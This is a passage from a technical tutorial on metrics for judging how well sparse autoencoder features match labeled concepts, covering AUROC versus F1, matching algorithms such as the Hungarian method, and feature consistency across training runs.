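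AUROC fails for the same reason that A looked like a cat detector. For an on/off feature that matches its concept perfectly, deleting half the labels lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, whatever fraction b of inputs contains the concept. AUROC falls by b / (2(2 − b)), which is 0.013 if the concept is in 5% of inputs and 0.00025 if it is in 0.1%. The real neurons show the same pattern. On the bird images, where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, AUROC fell for all neurons. On the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where a typical class appears in 0.1% of images, it fell by the required amount for only 21%.

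That 21% depends heavily on how far the score is required to fall. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the required fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, the figure rose to 78%, and when they raised it to 0.01, the figure dropped to 4%. So AUROC usually moves in the right direction, but by so little that sampling noise could easily hide the change. They argue that no cut-off solves this, because the fall in AUROC will always be below the cut-off if the concept is rare enough, whereas F1 for an ideal neuron falls by a third at any prevalence. This seems right for SAE features, which can be very rare.

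F1 passed on average, but among the output neurons of one scene classifier, it fell for only 57% of neurons when half the labels were deleted. The activation threshold was probably too strict there. If a neuron fires on 5 of the 100 images that carry the concept and on no others, its F1 is about 0.095. Deleting half the labels lowers it to only about 0.091 on average, so random variation often reverses the change. In the two settings with hidden neurons, the correct concept is unknown, so the evaluation used the concept with the highest IoU, which probably gives IoU and F1 a small advantage.

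The AUPRC that passed uses the label to predict whether the feature fires, which is also not the version most readers would expect. Yes-or-no labels have only one informative threshold, so the score becomes precision · recall + (1 − precision) · (share of inputs on which the feature fires). For a feature that seldom fires, this is close to precision times recall. The ordinary AUPRC, which uses the feature to detect the concept, did well on real neurons but failed in the simulation when the concept was on half of all inputs. In that case, doubling the labels puts the concept on nearly every input, so precision is close to 1 at every threshold.

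Random deletions and additions of labels are artificial mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced them with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database that records which categories contain which others. The same scores did well. Changing how many labels were deleted or added also had little effect on which scores did well. They describe passing these tests as necessary for a reliable score, but don't claim that it is sufficient.

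Judging by the same tests, a score that misses narrow or broad labels can be fixed by combining it with one that detects them. F1 does this by taking the harmonic mean of precision, which detects narrow labels, and recall, which detects broad ones. The harmonic mean of the two directions of AUROC, or of the two directions of balanced accuracy, works the same way, and both combinations passed the simulated tests.

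### Neurons whose concept is known

A score can pass both tests and still be bad at picking out the right concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used neurons whose concept is known in advance, such as the output neuron for an image class or the next-token output for a word. They scored every neuron against every candidate concept, pooled the pairs, and computed an AUPRC over pairs instead of inputs to measure how well the score ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for guessing.

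The paper is inconsistent about the number of settings. The description of the experiment gives ten, the caption of the results gives eight, and the appendix lists ten. Only the ten reproduce the published averages:

| Score, with the feature as detector | Average over ten settings |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 0.867 |
| AUPRC with the concept predicting the firing | 0.841 |
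| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.809 |
| Recall | 0.804 |
| AUROC | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.690 |
| Precision | 0.672 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The five scores that passed the label tests rank highest, but recall, which failed one of the tests, is only 0.01 behind F1. The gap is small partly because precision, recall, F1 and accuracy order the pairs identically in some settings. If every neuron fires on the same number of images and every class has the same number of images, all four depend only on the number of true positives. On the 1,000 ImageNet output neurons with true labels, all four reach 0.9989.

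A more revealing setting adds 400 broader classes, each containing several of the original ones. Precision drops to 0.08, since a neuron for one dog breed also has high precision for "dog" and "animal". Recall scores 0.86, F1 0.88, AUROC 0.81 and Pearson correlation 0.94. AUROC beat F1 in only two of the ten settings, the two with bird attributes, where the concepts are common.

The ordinary AUPRC did badly in the same cases, with 0.11 in the setting with broader classes and 0.13 and 0.40 on the bird attributes. This is probably because an uninformative feature's AUPRC roughly equals the concept's prevalence, so even an unrelated neuron gets a fairly high score on a common concept. The problem affects comparisons between concepts for one feature, but not between features on one concept.

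Oikarinen and colleagues think the continuous scores did better because binarising activations loses information. But keeping the activations isn't enough by itself, since AUROC keeps their order and still did worse than F1. The choice of neurons may also make Pearson correlation look better than it is. The test used output neurons with activations limited to between 0 and 1, so there were no extreme values like the one that lowered B's score to 0.44. SAE activations have no upper limit. The researchers also warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

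Cosine came second, but unlike the other scores in the test, it changes when a constant is added to every activation. For example, feature B has an activation of 1 on dog texts and 0 elsewhere. Adding 1 everywhere changes these values to 2 and 1. B still distinguishes dog texts exactly as well as before, and its correlation with "dog" is still 1, but its cosine with "dog" drops from 1 to 0.38, which is below its cosine with "animal" (0.42). A label present on all 1,000 texts would have a cosine of 0.98 with B.

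When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of the bird-attribute neurons, the result for cosine similarity on the known-neuron test fell from 99.07% to 0.93% according to their text, but from 0.899 to 0.044 according to their table. They don't explain the difference. They recommend Pearson correlation instead because the next layer can cancel out a hidden neuron's average activation, so that average has no functional meaning. The problem should be smaller for SAE features than for ordinary neurons, because SAE features are usually zero.

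### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Researchers still use AUROC to label neurons. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, look for the concept, or combination of concepts, that gives a neuron the highest AUROC. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, list three advantages of the score: it makes no assumption about how activations are distributed, needs no pixel-level labels, and comes with a test of statistical significance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) assigns each neuron of a protein model to the concept with the highest AUROC. In the example, that rule would label feature A "cat".

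The standard objection, which *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) repeats, is that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms when the concept is rare, as it does for A and "cat". *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision and recall for such data, and many researchers have concluded that AUPRC is the better summary.

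Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, disagree. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 inputs, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at every prevalence, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They see this as AUROC's main advantage, since it measures the classifier and not the dataset. They also tried subtracting AUPRC's baseline, dividing by it or rescaling, but none of these made AUPRC comparable across datasets.

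This is consistent with the table, where A's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.998 as irrelevant texts were added, because the added negatives were of a different kind. Richardson and colleagues drew extra negatives at random from the same distribution as the old ones. If we added non-cat texts to A's test set in their existing proportions, A would fire on 4% of them and its AUROC would stay at 0.98. The table instead added only easy negatives, texts that A never fires on. Richardson and colleagues also tested adding only easy negatives, using a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. AUROC rose and AUPRC didn't change. So AUROC depends on how many easy negatives the test set contains, not on prevalence as such. A general collection of texts contains a great many easy negatives for almost any concept.

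McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the belief that AUPRC is generally better for rare classes. They show that both scores average the false positive rate over the same thresholds, namely the activations t of the inputs with the concept:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) · average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

Here p is the prevalence and q(t) is the share of all inputs with an activation above t. The division by q(t) in AUPRC is the only difference from AUROC that depends on the feature. A's false positive rate for "cat" is 0.041. AUROC subtracts half of that from 1, because ties count as half, giving 0.98. AUPRC divides 0.041 by A's firing rate of 0.06 and multiplies by 1 − p, which is also 0.98, so it subtracts 0.67.

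Because of the division, AUPRC penalizes mistakes more heavily at the top of the ranking. Suppose six inputs are ranked from highest to lowest activation, and the concept is present in the second and sixth. The AUROC is 0.375 and the AUPRC is 0.42. Swapping the first two inputs or the last two corrects one mistake and raises AUROC to 0.50. But AUPRC rises to 0.67 with the first swap and only to 0.45 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general and conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter more, not on how rare the concept is. They recommend AUROC when missed cases matter more or when nobody yet knows which mistakes do, and AUPRC when false alarms matter more, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive experiments.

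They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which the concept is common. In one simulation, the concept was present in 5% of one group and 1% of another. They repeatedly generated random changes to the ranking and chose the one that gave the highest overall AUPRC. This improved the ranking within the first group but worsened it within the second. For a deception feature, AUPRC could similarly reward good performance on the kind of text where deception is frequent and give little weight to performance on other text.

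They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated the belief they dispute. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

These arguments are sound, but they address a different comparison from the one in the label tests. Richardson and colleagues and McDermott and colleagues compare classifiers on a fixed label, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues compare labels for a fixed neuron. When the label changes, so does the set of negatives. Under a narrow label such as "cat", A's correct firings on other animals count as a few errors among 980 negatives. AUROC goes wrong in this case, which neither defence addresses. AUROC is therefore much easier to justify for finding the best feature for a given concept than for finding the best concept for a given feature.

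Even with the label fixed, AUROC and F1 can legitimately rank two features differently. For example, suppose another feature fires on 15 of the 20 cat texts and nothing else. Its AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.98 for A, but its F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.50 for A. A is the better choice for someone who must not miss a cat text, and the other feature is better for someone who wants to read each firing as "this text is about a cat".

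Richardson and colleagues propose a partial AUROC for people who care mainly about the top of the ranking. It counts only the part of the curve up to a maximum false positive rate, which they set at 10%, and is rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.50. On the antibody task, a leading model beat a simple baseline by only 0.02 on the full AUROC (0.89 against 0.87) and by 0.07 on the partial one. For sparse features, 10% is probably too high. At that limit, feature A still scores higher for "cat" (0.89) than for "animal" (0.80). At 1%, it scores 0.56 for "cat" and 0.80 for "animal".

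Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that phi, another name for the MCC, should replace AUROC as the standard score. Phi ranks the concepts sensibly for feature A, with 0.76 for "animal" and 0.57 for "cat". But phi needs a threshold and changes with prevalence.

Since each score answers a different question, it helps to write the question down first:

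| Question about a feature and a concept | Score |
|---|---|
| When the feature fires, how often is the concept present? | Precision |
| How many of the inputs with the concept does the feature catch? | Recall |
| Do the firings and the labels cover the same inputs? | F1 or IoU |
| The same, if misses and false alarms have different costs | F-beta |
| The same, if the concept may be present on most inputs | Phi |
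| Do larger activations go with the concept? | Pearson correlation |
| Does an input with the concept usually have a higher activation than one without it? | AUROC |
| How free of false alarms is the top of the ranking, at this prevalence? | AUPRC |
| On what share of all inputs do firing and label agree? | Accuracy |

Balanced accuracy is the equivalent of AUROC for a feature that is only on or off. Pearson correlation is always a safer choice than cosine similarity. Some researchers report two scores because each measures something the other misses. For instance, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) measures both how well a neuron separates generated images of a concept from random images and how its activation correlates with the concept on real images.

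### How precisely each score can be estimated

A score from 1,000 texts is an estimate of the score on unlimited data, and some scores are much noisier than others. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derive bounds that put the estimate within √(1.84/m) of the true value with 95% confidence, where m is the number of inputs that effectively inform the score. For accuracy, m is the total number of inputs. For precision, it is the number of inputs on which the feature fires, for recall the number with the concept, and for IoU the number with either. For AUROC, m is p(1 − p) times the total number of inputs, where p is the fraction of inputs with the concept.

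For feature A and "cat" this gives:

| Score | Value | Effective number of texts | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 60 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 0.33 | 60 | 0.18 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 20 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 19.6 | 0.31 |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. But simulations by Yan and colleagues support the ordering for rare concepts. When the concept was present in 0.1% of inputs, AUROC and recall were much less certain than precision and IoU, but at 5%, AUROC was more certain than recall, precision and IoU. Accuracy had the smallest error in both cases, but it is still a poor measure of the match because it mostly reflects inputs without the concept.

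A practical way to check a neuron's label is to repeat the labeling on resampled data. Yan and colleagues resample the test set with replacement 100 times, keeping its size the same, and record which concept scores best each time. They then list these concepts, starting with the most frequent, until the list accounts for at least 95 of the runs. The list has one concept if the neuron's meaning is clear and several if it is uncertain.

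## Assigning features to concepts

An SAE with 10,000 features tested on 100 concepts has a million pair scores, most of them close to zero. To find a feature for each concept, or to give the whole SAE a single score, a researcher has to choose which pairs count. In the example, the F1 scores form this matrix:

| Feature | Animal | Dog | Cat | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
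| B | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The mean F1 over the four concepts can be anything from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the rule for choosing pairs.

### Best match and greedy matching

The simplest rule, best match, gives each concept the feature with the highest score in its column, so several concepts can share a feature. A is matched to both "animal" and "cat", B to "dog", and C or D to "legal", so the mean is (0.75 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.73. Klotz and colleagues call this rule one-to-one matching because each concept gets one feature, although they note that several concepts can get the same one.

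A one-to-one rule uses each feature at most once. The greedy version takes the highest score in the matrix, deletes its row and column, and repeats. In the example, it pairs B with "dog", A with "animal" and C with "legal". That leaves D and "cat", a pair that scores 0, and the mean drops to 0.60.

Greedy matching can go wrong because an early choice may block a better combination. Take two features and two concepts:

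| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching takes the pair scoring 0.9 and is then left with the one scoring 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other assignment totals 1.6. The loss can't get much worse than this, because the greedy total is always at least half of the best one. Each pair that greedy matching takes blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment, and neither can have a higher score than the pair taken.

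Another greedy rule goes through the concepts in a fixed order and gives each the best feature still available. Its result depends on the order. Starting with concept 1 gives 1.0, and starting with concept 2 gives 1.6. In *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026) compared this rule with the best possible one-to-one matching on microscope images, matching a program's outlines of cells to the true ones. They damaged the true outlines step by step, and the gap between the two rules grew as it became less clear which outline belonged to which cell, for instance when they merged neighbouring cells. Absorption and nested labels create a similar ambiguity, so the same thing could easily happen with SAE features.

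### The Hungarian algorithm

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. It does this without trying every assignment, which would take 24 attempts for four features and more than 3.6 million for ten. The algorithm minimises costs, so each score s first becomes a cost of 1 − s.

1. Subtract the lowest cost in each row from the whole row. Then subtract the lowest remaining cost in each column from the whole column.
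2. Look for a complete assignment that uses only zeros. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise, draw lines through rows and columns so that as few lines as possible cover every zero. Find the lowest cost that no line covers, subtract it from every uncovered cell, and add it to every cell where two lines cross. Return to step 2.

This works because a complete assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and each column. Subtracting an amount from a whole row lowers the total of every complete assignment equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. Step 3 amounts to subtracting from the uncovered rows and adding to the covered columns, which doesn't change the best assignment either. No value ever becomes negative, so no assignment can have a lower total than one made only of zeros.

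In the two-by-two matrix, step 1 leaves 0.6 in the entry for feature 2 and concept 2 and zeros everywhere else. The only complete assignment that uses only zeros pairs feature 1 with concept 2 and feature 2 with concept 1, which is the one that totals 1.6.

The running example also needs step 3. After step 1 its costs are:

| Feature | Animal | Dog | Cat | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
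| B | 0.43 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 |

C and D both have their only zero under "legal", so no complete assignment of zeros exists. Lines through row A, row B and the "legal" column cover all the zeros, and the smallest uncovered entry is 0.42. Subtracting it from the uncovered entries gives C and D a zero under "cat" as well. The algorithm can now pair A with "animal", B with "dog", C with "legal" and D with "cat". The total F1 is 2.42 and the mean is 0.60, the same as for greedy matching.

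The algorithm can match a feature to a concept it doesn't detect. It paired D with "cat" because nothing else was left, even though D never fires on a cat text, and swapping C and D would have given the same total. Even a high-scoring match can mislead, because the algorithm maximises the total score rather than the score of each pair. In the two-by-two matrix, it matches feature 1 to concept 2 although feature 1 fits concept 1 better. To find out what a particular feature detects, a researcher can compare the scores in its row instead.

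The running time grows with the cube of the number of features, so matching takes about eight times as long when the dictionary size doubles. It is still practical for large SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched two dictionaries of 65,536 features in a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

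There are usually far more features than labeled concepts. One solution is to add dummy concepts that score 0 with every feature until there are as many concepts as features. Features assigned to dummies stay unmatched. Versions of the algorithm for rectangular matrices don't need this padding, and their running time grows with the larger number times the square of the smaller one. For 100 concepts and 10,000 features, they need about 10,000 times less computation than the padded version.

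### Which failures each rule hides

C and D each detect a different half of the legal texts, but the rules so far credit only one of them. A more lenient rule combines several features into a group, which counts as firing when any member fires. Under this rule, C and D together have an F1 of 1.00 for "legal".

Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Instance Matching*, classify matching rules for image segmentation by two choices, which carry over to features. Can a concept have several features, and can a feature serve several concepts? In the example, the four combinations give these means:

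| | Each feature used once | Features reused |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Several features joined | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Joining features raises the score for "legal" from 0.67 to 1.00. Reusing features raises "cat" from 0 to 0.50, because A can be assigned to both "cat" and "animal". Allowing both also raises "animal" from 0.75 to 1.00, because B can cover the dogs that A misses and still be assigned to "dog".

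One-to-one matching is the strictest rule. It penalises splitting, absorption and missing concepts, but it also penalises redundant labels. If annotators had marked both "dog" and "canine" on the same 40 texts, B could be matched to only one of them, and the other would score close to zero because of the redundant labels rather than a flaw in the SAE.

Best match avoids this problem but partly hides missing concepts. For example, "cat" gets 0.50 even though the SAE has no cat feature. Stillwagon and colleagues criticise two common segmentation scores for the same flaw, since one large outline drawn around several cells can get credit for all of them.

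Joining features hides splitting, and joining with reuse also hides absorption. "Animal" gets a joined score of 1.00 although no single feature detects animals. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for deception can watch three features as easily as one, provided they know which three. But the joined score does not support the claim that the SAE has learned an animal feature.

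Großkopf and colleagues advise against allowing both joining and reuse. They argue that when several predictions are linked to several true objects, there is no consistent way to attribute the errors. This happens in the example, where A and B are both linked to "animal" and each is also linked to a second concept. But the objection is weaker for concepts than for objects in an image, because concepts can overlap. A text about dogs is also a text about animals, so B is evidence of both. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a feature for "yellow" that contributes to "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

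### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

The number of possible groups grows so fast with dictionary size that testing them all is impractical. Klotz and colleagues introduced a greedy search called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a group, or coalition, for one concept at a time. It uses only on/off firings z and on/off labels y.

1. Start with a residual r equal to y, a prediction ŷ that is 0 on every input, and an empty coalition.
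2. Select the feature whose firings have the highest F-beta score against r.
3. Remove the inputs on which that feature fires from the residual. In symbols, r becomes r AND NOT z.
4. Add the feature's firings to the prediction, so that ŷ becomes ŷ OR z.
5. If the F1 of ŷ against the original labels y has not risen, leave the feature out and stop. Otherwise add it to the coalition and return to step 2, up to a maximum of k features.

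For "legal", the search might first select C, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The residual is the 25 legal texts that C missed. D matches these perfectly and raises the F1 to 1.00, so the search stops. For "cat", it selects A and stops at 0.50, since A already covers every cat text and another feature would only add false alarms.

The residual makes the features complement each other. Taking the k features with the highest individual F1 can select several near-copies, each of which adds false alarms. Klotz and colleagues tested both methods with ten features per concept on photographs of everyday scenes, using a Matryoshka SAE (one trained on nested dictionaries of increasing size). After subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, taking the top ten features scored 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.16 with 2,048, while Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit scored 0.34 and 0.40.

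The search selects features by F-beta with β = 0.5, which favours precision, but uses F1 to decide when to stop. Precision matters more during selection because OR only adds firings, so later features can catch missed inputs but can't remove false alarms. Suppose a concept is present in 100 inputs. Feature X fires on 80 of them and on 60 other inputs, while Y and Z each fire on a different 45 of the 100 and on nothing else. Selecting by F1 starts with X, which scores 0.67 against 0.62 for Y. X's 60 false alarms then limit the coalition to an F1 of 0.77, even if later features catch everything X missed. Selecting by F0.5 starts with Y, which scores 0.80 against 0.61 for X, then adds Z and reaches an F1 of 0.95.

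Klotz and colleagues saw this pattern on photographs of birds with 312 labeled attributes. Selecting features by F1 gave good scores at first, but they soon stopped improving. Lower values of β needed more features but usually reached higher scores. They chose 0.5 as a compromise. When they allowed up to 20 features, half of the attributes used five or fewer and very few used more than ten. They suggest that an SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many. Scores levelled off after three features, so they use three by default.

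The formula that summarises their overall score joins a coalition's features with AND, while the algorithm uses OR. The AND must be a misprint, because the score they use to test edited images also treats a concept as active when at least one of its features fires. The difference is large when features split a concept. In the example, C and D never fire on the same text, so joining them with AND would give "legal" an F1 of 0. The same would happen to A and B for "animal", and the mean would be 0.38 instead of 0.88.

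However, OR doesn't fit one of their motivating examples. They imagine an SAE that splits "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly. Joining these with OR would predict a striped belly for every bird with stripes anywhere and for every bird with a visible belly. Detecting a striped belly would need something closer to AND. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit can therefore recover a concept that the SAE has divided into separate cases, as with C and D, but not one it represents as a combination of properties.

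Joining features also makes it easier to get a good score by luck. If a dictionary had a separate feature for every text, a coalition of 50 features would match "legal" perfectly without any of them representing law. Limiting coalitions to a few features helps, as does choosing the coalition on one set of inputs and scoring it on another. Klotz and colleagues also subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

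### Averaging over concepts or over features

All the means so far are averages over concepts. Some researchers instead find the best concept for each feature and average over features. In the example, A gets 0.75, B gets 1.00, and C and D get 0.67 each, for a mean of 0.77 instead of 0.73.

The two numbers are close by coincidence. An average over concepts measures how well the SAE covers the labels, while an average over features measures how well a typical feature matches some label. If the SAE consisted of four copies of B, the average over features would be 1.00 and the average over concepts would be 0.39. If it had A, B, C and D plus 96 features that fire only on the unlabeled texts, the average over concepts would still be 0.73, but the average over features would fall to 0.03.

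In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known true features. They match each SAE feature to its closest true feature and average the F1 scores over the SAE features. They recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features, so even a perfect score would leave at least three quarters of the true features without a match. They chose this smaller size deliberately, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model does. To detect duplicates, they also report uniqueness, the number of different true features matched divided by the number of SAE features. In the example, three different concepts are the best match for four features, so the uniqueness is 0.75.

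### Charging for unmatched features

Neither average counts unmatched items on both sides. Image segmentation has a score that does. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptic Segmentation*, introduced panoptic quality (PQ) for programs that divide an image into non-overlapping segments, such as individual cars or the sky. Applied to features and concepts, it is

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched pairs) / (M + ½U_f + ½U_c)

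where M is the number of matched pairs, U_f the number of unmatched features and U_c the number of unmatched concepts. This equals the average IoU of the matched pairs multiplied by M / (M + ½U_f + ½U_c), which is an F1 score that counts segments instead of inputs.

A pair can match only if its IoU is above 0.5. With image segments, this makes the matching unique without any search. Let g be a true segment and p₁ and p₂ two predicted ones. The IoU of each prediction with g is at most the share of g that it covers. Since p₁ and p₂ don't overlap, those shares add up to at most 1, so at most one IoU can be above 0.5. This proof fails for SAE features because several can fire on the same input. Two copies of B would both have an IoU of 1 with "dog", so a researcher would still need a rule for choosing between them.

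In the example, A matches "animal" with an IoU of 0.60 and B matches "dog" with an IoU of 1.00. C and D each have an IoU of exactly 0.50 with "legal", and a match requires more than 0.50. This leaves two features and two concepts unmatched, so PQ is 1.60 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.40. If C had fired on one more legal text, it would have matched and PQ would have been 0.53. Großkopf and colleagues avoid this sensitivity to the threshold by averaging PQ over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

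PQ would penalize large dictionaries far too heavily. An SAE with 16,384 features that matched 100 concepts perfectly would score 100 / (100 + 8,142), or 0.01, because of its 16,284 unmatched features. Many of those features might correspond to real but unlabeled concepts. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent low-level or background properties that matter to the model.

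Kirillov and colleagues had a similar problem with pixels that annotators had left unlabeled, and used two rules to solve it. They remove unlabeled pixels from each predicted segment before calculating its IoU. After matching, they also ignore any unmatched segment that consists mostly of unlabeled pixels. The second rule would suit SAEs well. It would avoid penalizing an unmatched feature that fires mainly on texts without a labeled concept, but would still penalize D, which fires only on legal texts and duplicates C. The first rule would be a mistake for SAEs because it would hide real false alarms. A feature that fired on all 50 legal texts and on 500 unlabeled ones would score as a perfect legal detector.

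A score that doesn't penalize extra predictions can stay perfect despite errors. When Stillwagon and colleagues added more and more false cells to correct images, SEG, a common score for cell tracking, stayed at 1.0. An average over concepts likewise doesn't fall when a model has useless features. Stillwagon and colleagues also object that PQ responds too slowly to missing and extra objects because it gives them only half weight.

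Großkopf and colleagues compared matching rules on four image segmentation models, with the threshold lowered to 0.1. For countable objects, the best model's PQ was 64.8 out of 100 with one-to-one matching, 66.1 when several predictions could be joined, and 64.7 when a prediction could be reused. All three rules ranked the four models in the same order. Results may be less stable for SAEs, where features often split and the labels overlap.

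### Matching directions between training runs

All of these rules match features to concepts by where they fire. Researchers can also compare directions. Each feature has a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, which is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. If the true directions are known, as in artificial data, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |a_i · b_j| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖)

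Here a_i and b_j are directions from the two dictionaries, the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings, and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. Hungarian matching finds the maximum. Despite its name, MCC averages absolute cosine similarities rather than correlations, and it doesn't depend on the order, lengths or signs of the features.

A feature can fire on exactly the texts that contain a concept and still have a different direction from the concept. Suppose the "dog" and "animal" directions are perpendicular and equal in length, and feature B has absorbed "animal", so its direction is their sum. B still fires on exactly the dog texts, so its F1 is 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the dog direction is only 0.71.

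MCC needs no labels, so it can also compare two SAEs trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared for SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these had clear, accurate explanations, so a concept with no matching feature in one SAE may have one in another.

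Paulo and Belrose also tried matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, with reuse allowed. Most features got the same similarity under both rules, the average was only slightly higher with reuse, and the proportion of shared features hardly changed. In the running example, however, reuse raised the mean from 0.60 to 0.73. The results probably differ because two dictionaries of the same size seldom have many features with the same best match, whereas nested labels such as "cat" and "animal" do share one. The small difference between the rules when comparing training runs is therefore not evidence that the choice is harmless for labeled concepts.

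Song and colleagues are more optimistic about consistency, reporting an average MCC of about 0.80 between training runs for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. This is not directly comparable with 42%, because 0.80 is an average similarity and 42% is the share of features that pass a strict test. But part of the difference is probably real. In Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must have been below 0.72. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, and Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as large and picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

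The two papers have conflicting results on which SAEs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ones trained with the older sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁, even at the same level of sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant the most stable of seven types. The two studies used different models, layers and tuning, so it is hard to tell which result generalises.

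Song and colleagues used artificial data to check whether agreement between runs indicates that an SAE has found the true features. With 16 true features in eight dimensions and SAEs of the same size, the MCC with the true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the older type, and the MCC between runs ended at similar values. The 0.63 is less impressive than it looks, because two random directions in eight dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.29, and the Hungarian algorithm selects pairs that are more similar than average.

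When the SAE had 160 features and the data only 80, the MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the MCC between runs was 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several SAE features can match one true feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. The formula probably contributes to the gap too. n is 80 in the comparison with the true features, so the 80 worst-matching SAE features don't count, but it is 160 between runs, so every feature does. With 80 SAE features and 800 true ones, both scores were lower, at 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Here n is again 80, so the 0.75 includes no penalty for the 720 or more true features that the SAE left out.

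An average over all features can also hide large differences between common and rare ones. In one pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.96 for the features that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. Many of their unmatched features fired more often than matched ones, but the rarest features also tended to have no counterpart. A feature for something as rare as deception may therefore be among the least likely to reappear in another training run, even when the average MCC is high.

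## Clustering indices when each input has one feature and one label

The scores so far rate one feature against one concept, or choose which of those pairs to count. Clustering indices compare two groupings of the same inputs, one by feature and one by label, and give a single number without pairing features with concepts. They require every input to belong to exactly one group on each side, but SAE features rarely divide inputs this way.

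### Turning features into groups

The simplest way to force features into groups is to assign each input to its most active feature. This costs nothing in the running example, because no text activates two features. The labels need the same treatment. "Animal" overlaps with "dog" and "cat", so it has to go, and the labels become dog, cat, other animal and legal. Without the 850 texts that have no label, the two groupings compare like this:

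| Feature | Dog | Cat | Other animal | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 150 |

In a real SAE with an L0 between 20 and 200, the rule keeps only one active feature per input. Suppose A also fired on the dog texts. If B were more active than A on those texts, the rule would still assign them all to B and the table would stay the same, so no index calculated from it can detect absorption. If A were more active, the rule would assign all the dog texts to A and leave B with none, although B would still be a perfect dog detector.

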